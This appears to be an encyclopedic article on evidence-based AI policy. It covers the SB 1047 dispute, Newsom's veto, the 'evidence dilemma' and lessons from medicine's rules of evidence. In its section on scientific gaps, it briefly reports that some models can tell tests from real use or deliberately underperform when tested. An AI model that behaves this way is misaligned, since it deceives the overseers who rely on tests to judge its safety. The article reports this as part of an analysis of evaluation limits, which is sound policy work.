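# Evidence-based AI policy and the demand for observed harm before regulating

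## The dispute over SB 1047 and the evidence dilemma

Evidence-based AI policy is the idea that governments should regulate artificial intelligence based on scientific evidence about its risks. Hardly anyone objects to that general idea, but people disagree about a stricter version, which says lawmakers should not regulate the most capable AI systems until there is empirical evidence of the harms the rules would prevent. Some members of the US Congress, technology investors and academic researchers have argued for versions of this view. Their opponents reply that there may be no evidence of a catastrophe until it happens, or that nobody will gather the evidence unless the law requires it.

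The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a medical paper and explain a laboratory procedure, whereas older AI programs typically did one job. The worry is catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. In a background paper for a hearing, a California State Assembly committee called the risks from frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but added that the consequences could be catastrophic or even existential. This combination causes most of the difficulty in deciding when to regulate.

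Observed harm is damage that has already happened and that someone can trace to an AI system, such as a blackmailer using an AI-generated nude image to extort a teenager. A model giving a tester correct advice on growing a dangerous pathogen is not observed harm, although it may be good evidence that harm is possible. People who say "there is no evidence" often mean evidence of observed harm, while people who say "there is plenty" often mean evidence that harm is possible.

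The evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence must be before anyone makes a decision, and the burden of proof is the duty to supply that evidence. The burden falls on the state if a legislature must show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, and on the company if it must show that its model is safe before selling it. Either the standard or the burden can change without the other, and even a modest standard may be hard to meet for a party without access to the facts.

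Any standard of evidence will sometimes give the wrong answer. A false alarm means acting against a danger that was not real, which results in lost products and wasted compliance work. A missed alarm means failing to act against a real danger. With a fixed body of evidence, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed ones, and a laxer standard does the reverse, so only better evidence can reduce both.

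### What the bill required

These questions became practical in California in 2024, when the legislature took up Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, Wiener amended it heavily in mid-August, and the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16. The Senate then approved it again, 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

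The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until the end of 2026, a model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that trained a covered model further would also have come under the law if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute, adjusted for inflation.

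The bill targeted "critical harm", which legislators defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. Legislators excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion served as a rough test of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing technologies already make possible.

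SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of this protocol, which described how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have had 72 hours to report to the state Attorney General any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces).

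SB 1047's largest fines applied only where a violation caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In those cases, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which did not require harm.

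This arrangement was partly a concession. Wiener had argued that the state should get ahead of harms instead of waiting for them, but he accepted amendments from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, those amendments narrowed the state's power to sue before any damage had occurred. By the time the bill reached the governor, its heaviest sanction applied only after observed harm or something close to it, while the duties to test and report did not depend on harm. The bill also split the burden of proof between developers, who had to produce evidence about their own models, and the state, which had to prove a violation in court.

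### The letters from Congress and Wiener's reply

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and the senior minority member of the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In the sentence that later writers on evidence-based AI policy have quoted most, she wrote that there is "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models in the form of mass casualties or weapons. In a footnote to that sentence, she cited work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the societal impact of openly released models. She contrasted this lack of evidence with "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which she said communities already faced.

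Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, attribute the sentence to a different letter, which Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California sent to Newsom on 15 August. The two letters make similar arguments. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the eight wrote that methods for understanding AI's safety risks were "still in their infancy". They also complained that the bill focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable risks such as deepfakes. They asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The other signatories were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

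The demand for observed harm was only one part of Lofgren's case. She also argued that the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties, because without standardised evaluations a developer could not confidently confirm that a system was capable of critical harm. That objection would apply even if the danger were certain. She also feared that companies would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, if they were held responsible for what others did with them. She concluded that much of the bill imposed requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis" and that the legislature should set the bill aside for further study.

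After the mid-August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again, this time to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. They still found a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. But they supported precautions against AI-assisted weapons before any attack had happened, and proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. They also welcomed the bill's new public reporting requirements, because these would reveal more about frontier systems and "their true risks". Their position on whether the state should compel disclosure was close to Wiener's.

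A coalition of trade groups and think tanks went further than any member of Congress. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) describes the harms the bill addresses as "entirely theoretical" in a heading, and cites the fact that there were "no real-world examples" of people misusing such models to cause mass casualties. Of the main objections to SB 1047, this comes closest to a pure demand for observed harm. Applied consistently, it would rule out any regulation to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

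Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August, four days before the letter from the eight. Wiener (2024) replied to the charge of hypothetical risk in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, calling the risks well documented and pointing out that the developers themselves acknowledged them. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a potential threat from their models, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, listed the same area as a concern. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.

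All of this is expert testimony, forecasts or test results rather than evidence of harm that has happened. Whether it answers Lofgren depends on which kind of evidence she was entitled to ask for. Wiener argued that evidence of a dangerous and growing capability justified a duty to test, but he did not say that the harms had occurred.

Wiener was more persuasive on the maturity of testing. The largest developers had already promised the White House and an international meeting in Seoul that they would run such evaluations, so it was odd to call them impossible when a statute required them. NIST had recently issued draft guidance, and the enrolled bill told developers to "consider" it, a weaker duty than the adherence Lofgren had objected to. If lawmakers waited for the standards to become completely clear, he wrote, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". Lofgren's point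 still partly holds, since companies can promise to run tests whose results nobody yet knows how to interpret.

Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the eight letter-writers. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi rejected the idea that society should wait for "perfect information about risk" before reducing it. This is a little unfair to the letter-writers, who had asked for better information, not perfect information. Prominent researchers also supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and stressed that it did not create a licensing regime.

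### What Newsom asked for

Newsom's veto message supports a different reading of the veto from the one commentators often give, that it was a victory for the view that regulation should wait for evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues, for instance, write that Newsom and the members of Congress opposed the bill by highlighting that nobody had empirically observed the risks it addressed. They accurately quote Newsom as wanting an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" and risk management "rooted in science and fact".

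Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objects mainly to the bill's thresholds. He writes that the key question is whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computation used to build them, or to evaluate "the system's actual risks" regardless of size. He argues that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone had deployed the system in a high-risk setting or given it sensitive data. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a scholarly survey, gives the same explanation for the veto.

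The dangerous small model is hypothetical, and Newsom cites no observed harm from one. On this point he objects that the bill covered too little of the future risk, which is close to the opposite of saying that the risk was unproven.

Newsom agrees with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He says California should adopt safety protocols and proactive guardrails, with enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he disagrees with those who see no problem to solve. But he rejects a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" behind it, and says a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

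According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom announced in a statement accompanying the veto that he would work with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a trajectory analysis of frontier models, "their capabilities and attendant risks". A trajectory analysis is a study of where capabilities are heading, so measurements of what models can do, and projections from those measurements, would presumably qualify as evidence. It does not require harm to have already occurred. Casper and colleagues combine Newsom's demand for evidence with his phrase about practices "rooted in science and fact", but that phrase comes from a passage describing work already under way in federal and state agencies.

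Some of Newsom's language seems sympathetic to the demand for observed harm. He praises federal guidance meant to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", wording that also appears in Lofgren's letter of 7 August. He takes credit for signing over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks", and he closes by speaking of "actual threats". But the sympathy is only a matter of emphasis, because he explicitly rejects observed harm as a condition for acting.

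In his veto message, Newsom does not say how confident a projection must be, who should make it, or what result would have persuaded him to sign. His contrast between size and actual risk also has a practical problem. Someone has to test a system to learn its actual risk, and the bill used size to decide whose models needed testing. A regulator who drops the size threshold needs another way to choose. In his statement on the veto, which the California State Senate published, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and he called absurd any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

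Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". The two politicians used nearly the same words for different requirements. In California, the governor's expert group took up the matter in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which has a section on evidence "beyond observed harms". Wiener then took it up in a new bill, SB 53.

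### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". The report is a scientific assessment that governments requested after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and it makes no policy recommendations. Some of its contributors disagree about what to do but evidently agree that the dilemma exists. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, had publicly supported SB 1047. The writing group for the second edition includes Casper, as well as Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, two of the researchers whose calls for stronger evidence Casper had criticised.

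The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers who must respond to fast and sometimes unexpected advances in AI. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

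In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still weigh the risks of acting early against those of waiting, but they describe both differently. Acting early may now lead to "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and the executive summary warns of "entrenching" measures that do not work. Waiting may leave societies vulnerable to potentially serious harm, but the dilemma is now stated without the warning that mitigation could become impossible. The new wording therefore makes the risk of acting too soon sound greater and the risk of delay vaguer. It would be rash to infer a change in position from a few words, especially as the same edition contains more alarming evidence than the first. For example, several developers had released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices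 develop biological weapons.

The newer wording does cover a mistake that is neither a false alarm nor a missed one. A government can be right that a danger is real and still pass a rule that fails to reduce it or makes things worse. Newsom's complaint about thresholds concerned this kind of mistake. He wanted to know whether this particular law would catch the dangerous models, and evidence that the danger exists would not answer that.

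Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers keep to themselves. They say market failures and institutional problems make it worse.

The scientific gaps are basic. Developers cannot reliably train a model to behave as they intend, or explain why it gave a particular answer. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Some models can also tell a test from real use, or perform below their ability when tested. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. These problems support Lofgren's remark about the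 infancy of the field, but immature tests can miss a real danger as easily as they can indicate a false one.

Developers' control of information is a separate obstacle that better science would not remove. Companies know what data they trained on, which safety problems arose along the way and how the model did on internal tests, but they disclose part of this at most. Their best internal models are often more capable than anything outsiders can examine. Universities can't easily build their own copies to study, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but it means that a regulator who bears the burden of proof must rely on evidence held by the company being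 regulated.

One market failure is that many of the harms fall on third parties, so a developer has too little reason to prevent them. Competition is another, since a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. It is also unclear how much a developer would have to pay under existing liability law, because responsibility for a harm may be shared by the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it, and the user. Bengio and colleagues observe that these problems would persist even if the evidence were available.

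Finally, major legislation usually takes years, while leading AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. SB 1047 took only about a year from Wiener's first published outline to the veto, but its method of regulating models by training compute was already ageing. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, rather than during training. Bengio and colleagues note that this may weaken rules that rely on training compute. The development lends some support to Newsom's objection, although his message did not mention it.

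Waiting does not address all of these causes. It may close some of the scientific gaps if researchers have access to the models, but it does little to make companies publish what they would rather keep private or to change who pays for an accident. How much people expect from waiting therefore depends partly on which cause they think matters most, and they have taken four positions based on that judgement.

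Some people, including the venture capitalist Martin Casado, argue that governments should rely on existing law until research shows what risk AI adds to that of earlier computer systems. Casper and colleagues would start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to test, document and report, because they argue that too high an evidentiary standard keeps regulators ignorant. Advocates of if-then commitments would decide in advance which safeguards apply once a stated capability or finding appears, so that the debate over what evidence is sufficient happens before the evidence arrives. Supporters of a precautionary approach argue that a serious threat of catastrophic or irreversible harm is enough to justify restrictions before anyone has observed the harm.

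## What evidence-based policy took from medicine

The phrase "evidence-based" came to AI policy from medicine, where doctors have spent decades working out which kinds of study to trust and how sure to be before recommending a treatment. AI policy has nothing comparable. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that public health has a formal system for scoring evidence, and that other fields have more mature ways of deciding what is credible. People who call for evidence-based AI policy often invoke medicine's authority without adopting its detailed rules, some of which count against requiring observed harm before regulating.

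### From Cochrane's lecture to the US Evidence Act

Archie Cochrane, a Scottish epidemiologist, thought the British health service was paying for many treatments that nobody had properly tested. He argued this in a lecture in Edinburgh on 20 March 1972 and in a short book, *Effectiveness and Efficiency*. The Nuffield Trust's *Random reflections on the Cochrane half centenary* (2022) marks the lecture's 50th anniversary.

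In *Random Reflections*, Blunt quotes the passages in which Cochrane ranked types of evidence. Cochrane rated clinical opinion low, because a doctor relying on it measures nothing and never learns "what would have happened if the patients had had no treatment". He thought observational studies were better but still "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he preferred randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment at random. He made an exception for drugs that prevented deaths so obviously that no trial was necessary.

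Cochrane wrote for administrators as well as doctors. He said the administrators' main job was "to make choices between alternatives", for which they needed comparable figures on benefit and cost. The idea therefore concerned public spending from the start, although he had in mind choices between treatments rather than laws.

Twenty years later the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, made up mostly of doctors at McMaster University in Canada, brought the name "evidence-based medicine" to a wide medical readership. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992) gave the example of a junior doctor whose patient, a 43-year-old man, has just had his first seizure. In the old style of practice, her seniors tell her that the risk of another seizure is high, and she tells the patient the same. In the new style, she searches the medical literature, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68. She can then tell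 him that his risk is between 43 and 51 percent in the first year, but probably below 20 percent once he has gone 18 months without a seizure.

The group admitted that nobody had shown that patients did better under doctors trained this way. It replied that evidence-based medicine had never required "a rejection of all innovations" that lacked definitive proof. When good evidence is missing, doctors rely on weaker evidence and biological reasoning, though the group warned that compelling reasoning had often proved misleading.

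By 1996 critics were complaining of "cookbook" medicine. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) replied in *Evidence based medicine* with a definition that is still in use: "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. By "best" they meant the best available, and they held that the right type of study depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know how a disease usually develops needs a study that follows patients over time rather than a randomised trial. Randomised trials are the "gold standard" for judging whether a treatment does more good than harm, but the paper made exceptions for successful treatments of otherwise fatal conditions and for decisions that cannot wait.

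Governments took up the language soon afterwards. Tony Blair's Labour Party won the British election of 1997 on the slogan "what counts is what works", and in 1999 his government set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) to judge which treatments the health service should offer. In the United States, Congress passed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act with support from both parties, and President Trump signed it in January 2019. The act requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence on their main policy questions, appoint evaluation officers and publish more of their data. It does not set a level of proof that agencies must reach before regulating, so it is a stronger precedent for having government produce evidence than for delaying regulation until evidence is available.

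### Why randomised trials rank high

Suppose people who take a drug live longer than people who don't. The gap between the two groups combines the drug's effect with any gap that would have existed without it, since those who take the drug may be younger, richer or more careful about their health. Epidemiologists call this second part confounding. They can adjust for age and income, but not for a trait nobody measured. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the groups will on average be alike in every other respect, measured or not. Chance may still leave them unequal in a particular trial, but statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone is likely to produce.

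Britain's Medical Research Council published an early randomized trial in 1948. Its researchers randomly assigned 107 tuberculosis patients to bed rest alone or to bed rest with a new antibiotic, streptomycin. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 without it. Some tuberculosis patients recover on their own, so without the second group the researchers could not have known how many of the survivors the drug had helped.

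Studies without randomisation can mislead doctors, as they did with hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies found less heart disease among women who took it, and many doctors concluded that it protected the heart. Randomised trials later showed that it increased the risk. Gordon Guyatt, who chaired the 1992 working group, has cited the case to warn against making recommendations without considering the quality of the evidence.

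The hierarchy of evidence applies this reasoning by ranking types of evidence according to how much room they leave for confounding or other bias. Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, usually come first, followed by single randomised trials. Below them are cohort studies, which follow treated and untreated people over time, and case-control studies, which compare the histories of people with and without a disease. Reports of individual cases come next, and expert opinion is usually last.

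The ranking is only a rough guide, because a large, careful cohort study can be more informative than a small, badly run trial. Michael Rawlins, who chaired NICE for its first 14 years, thought that people took the ranking too literally. In *What Constitutes Credible Evidence* (2013), he argued that the important question is whether a method is fit for its purpose, and that decision makers must use judgement, for which "hierarchies are no substitute".

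Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, because a trial of that size would miss an effect that common about 5 percent of the time. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen went on sale in 1980 after trials on more than 3,000 patients, and its maker withdrew it two years later after reports of deaths. The catastrophes that some people fear from AI may be much rarer than these side effects, so even medicine's most trusted method would be badly suited to assessing them.

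### How GRADE rates evidence

Many medical organisations now use a more flexible system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from non-randomised studies of treatments starts at low. Reviewers then move the rating up or down.

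BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons for lowering the certainty rating of a body of evidence. The studies may be biased in design, too small to give a precise answer, or inconsistent with one another. They may be indirect, meaning they examined different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. It lists three reasons for raising the rating: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and evidence that any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

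The link between smoking and lung cancer shows why it matters that observational evidence can be rated up. Nobody could ethically have assigned people to smoke for decades. But smokers got lung cancer at many times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at a higher rate than light ones, so the evidence was strong even while tobacco companies were exploiting the remaining doubt. Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who designed the streptomycin trial, helped establish the link using observational studies.

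GRADE separates certainty about the facts from the strength of a recommendation. A strong recommendation means that almost everyone who understood the choice would make it, while a weak or "conditional" one means that informed people might reasonably differ. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) explain in *GRADE guidelines* that the strength also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, on cost, and on what patients value. They want panels to state those values openly, in numbers if possible. One American panel on blood-clot prevention, for example, assumed that a typical patient would consider preventing one stroke as good as avoiding three serious gastrointestinal bleeds, a ratio that no trial could have supplied. Lawmakers must make a similar judgement when they weigh false alarms against missed alarms in AI policy, but they seldom write down a ratio.

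### Parachutes, masks and class sizes

The best-known attack on the demand for trials is a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003). Smith and Pell searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that some people survive falls without parachutes and some are injured while using them, and suggested that people who jump without one may be less healthy to begin with. They concluded that either common sense has a place "under exceptional circumstances", or the strictest advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for a trial.

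Fifteen years later, another group of researchers ran the trial and reported it in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018). They approached 92 aircraft passengers, of whom 23 agreed to take part, and randomly gave each participant a parachute or an empty backpack. The participants jumped an average of 0.6 metres from an aircraft parked on the ground. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the parachute had no measurable benefit. The people who had declined to take part were flying at an average of 9,146 metres and 800 kilometres per hour. The researchers wanted to show that when people already believe a treatment works, those who need it most may refuse to risk going without it, leaving a trial full of people who have little to gain.

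The second joke is more useful for AI, since a model's clean result in a restricted test can mislead in the same way. The first joke is easy to misuse. By early 2016, medical authors citing Smith and Pell had compared 35 practices to parachutes. Researchers had completed, started or planned randomised trials of 22 of them, and the results showed a clear benefit for only six. Large reviews of the medical literature have also found hundreds of established practices that trials later overturned. An AI rule may be too obviously sensible to need evidence, but doctors have often been wrong when they said this about treatments.

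Defenders of evidence-based medicine also reply that their rules already allow for cases like the parachute. When certainty is low, a panel using GRADE should make only a conditional recommendation "under all but special circumstances" (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). GRADE's developers have described five such circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* explains that in all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved a strong recommendation wrong.

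One of the five is a life-threatening situation in which weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* gives the example of plasma or vitamin K for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. In another, which is closer to the AI debate, a panel may strongly recommend against a treatment if its benefits are well established but modest and weak evidence suggests that it could cause catastrophic harm. GRADE's developers give the example of testosterone for men who have or are at risk of prostate cancer. This exception would fit frontier models only partly, since many people expect their benefits to be much more than modest.

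Panels use these exceptions often, perhaps too often. In the critical care guidelines examined in *Above the GRADE*, 69 of 215 strong recommendations lacked evidence of high or moderate quality. Of those 69, 47 rested on low or very low quality evidence, and the most common justification, used for 20 of the 47, was a life-threatening situation. In a field where nearly every patient is in danger, an exception for emergencies can cover many of the cases the rule was meant to govern. Advocates of AI regulation who invoke catastrophe would also be tempted to overuse such an exception.

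The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises a different objection. She argues that a good trial shows that a policy worked where it was tested, but not whether it will work elsewhere. In their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*, Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss an experiment in Tennessee in which young children randomly assigned to smaller classes learned more. California then cut class sizes across the state in 1996, with disappointing results. It had to hire thousands of teachers quickly, many of them unqualified, and find classrooms for them. Tennessee's experiment had depended on trained teachers and spare rooms, which Cartwright calls support factors, and nobody could have learned this from the average result alone.

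GRADE reviewers can lower their rating for indirectness, but Cartwright would say that a lower rating only records the problem. Someone still has to work out which conditions made the policy succeed. An AI testing rule that works at a company with a large safety team might achieve little at one without the staff to interpret the tests.

In April 2020, Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who wrote a popular textbook on evidence-based medicine, and several colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that the public should wear face masks against COVID-19, although no trial had tested this. They appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a serious threat can justify action before the science is certain. Masks were cheap, they argued, and even a modest reduction in transmission could save many lives while cases were multiplying. Opponents replied that masks might do harm, for example by making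 people careless about keeping their distance.

Later trials did not clearly settle whether masks worked. In a Danish trial of about 6,000 adults, 1.8 percent of those advised to wear masks became infected, compared with 2.1 percent of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. But that trial measured protection for the wearer, and Greenhalgh had argued for masks mainly as a way to protect other people. In a much larger trial in Bangladesh that promoted masks to whole villages, mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. Greenhalgh's argument never depended on certainty that masks worked, because acting imposed little burden and could be reversed. Supporters of an AI law could borrow her reasoning only if they showed that both conditions held for that particular law.

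Paul Cairney, a political scientist, doubts that policymakers could follow the medical model even if they wanted to. In *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2016), he argues that they have too little time and attention to consider all the evidence, so they rely on trusted sources, gut feeling and established beliefs. Research can reduce their uncertainty about facts, but it cannot remove what he calls ambiguity over which problem to care about. The dispute over SB 1047 fits his description quite well. Better measurements would not have settled whether Lofgren and Wiener should put discrimination or weapons first. But Cairney is describing how governments behave, and someone who wants them to use evidence better can accept all of his account.

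### Whether the treatment is the law or the AI system

In medicine, a treatment needs evidence behind it, and without any the doctor usually leaves the patient alone. Applying this rule to AI requires deciding what counts as the treatment. The opponents of SB 1047 in effect assumed it was the bill. On that view, the state had to show that its proposed intervention in a growing industry was needed. But a company also intervenes when it releases a new model to millions of people in a society that was managing without it. If the model is the treatment, the company has to provide the evidence.

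American drug law follows this second view. After a toxic medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used that law to withhold approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. When she first refused to clear it, she had no proof that it caused birth defects, but she thought the company's safety data were inadequate. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

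Since Congress tightened the law in 1962, manufacturers have had to show that a drug is safe, provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works, and wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA also had outside experts review drugs introduced since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, and few manufacturers had a reason to find out whether they worked until the law required them to prove it.

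Many calls for evidence-based AI policy put the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug regulation puts it on the manufacturer. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have put some of the burden on developers, but it was much less strict than drug regulation because developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. Applying the medical analogy literally, with the model as the drug, would therefore produce a stricter law than SB 1047.

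There are good reasons not to apply the drug-approval model literally to AI. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use at a stated dose, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses, and there is no agreed test that would prove it safe in all of them. Requiring approval can also hurt consumers. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, at a net cost to consumers, though other researchers pointed out that it had fallen in other countries too. And most products, including nearly all software, go on sale without prior approval, so supporters of a drug-style regime must explain why frontier models should be regulated like medicines.

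But treating the law as the drug does not lead to a demand for observed harm either. Doctors prescribe blood pressure pills to people who have never had a stroke, because trials have shown that the pills prevent strokes. Doctors need evidence that the treatment reduces a risk, but the patient does not have to suffer the harm first. Such evidence is harder to get for AI, because the trials could count strokes among thousands of other people, while nobody can count catastrophes of a kind that has never occurred.

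Drug regulators have faced a version of this problem. They cannot ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas or anthrax to see whether an antidote works, and they cannot reasonably wait for an attack to find out. Since 2002, the FDA has therefore been able to approve such drugs based on animal studies, usually in more than one species, if scientists understand reasonably well how the poison and the antidote work. The manufacturer must still show that the drug is safe in people. The agency first used this rule in 2003, when it approved a pill to protect soldiers against the nerve agent soman.

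## The case for waiting until AI is shown to add risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against SB 1047. After the veto, he argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that AI policy should depart from existing law only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He wrote that discussion of those risks had so far consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals.

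Casado accepts some rules for the industry. Every computer system already falls under policies governments have developed over decades, and he thinks many of them work, such as the laws that let police intercept digital communications. He thinks others, such as putting backdoors in phones and encryption, have failed every time, and he expects them to fail with AI too unless the risk has materially changed. He therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new kind of rule. In a later podcast episode, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues argued that until governments understand the marginal risks better, they should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models.

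He supports the rule with two warnings about AI that he thinks proved mostly wrong. He writes that many people called GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, too dangerous to release, but that companies have since run far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People also warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had not seen "a single meaningful example" of this.

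These are fair points against anyone who predicts disaster from each new model. But the GPT-2 example covers only models up to 2024, and a good record at one level of ability is weaker evidence about the next level. The election example covers only one use of deepfakes, and by then deepfakes had already done a good deal of harm in another use.

### How to measure the risk AI adds

Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology", that requires a fundamental shift in policy. His example is the internet, which brought worms (programs that spread themselves) and made the countries that relied most on computers the most vulnerable. He says that leading academics have already proposed focusing on marginal risk, but they define it differently. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), the paper Lofgren cited in her letter to Wiener, Kapoor,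 Bommasani and colleagues define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search.

The academic definition treats marginal risk as an amount and leaves open what governments should do about it. Suppose a model lets fraudsters cheat twice as many pensioners with a familiar scam. The marginal risk is large by the academic definition, but it may be zero by Casado's, because fraud is an old class of risk that existing law covers. His definition also counts a risk as marginal only if it requires new policy, so his opponents must show that new policy is needed before they can say that any marginal risk exists.

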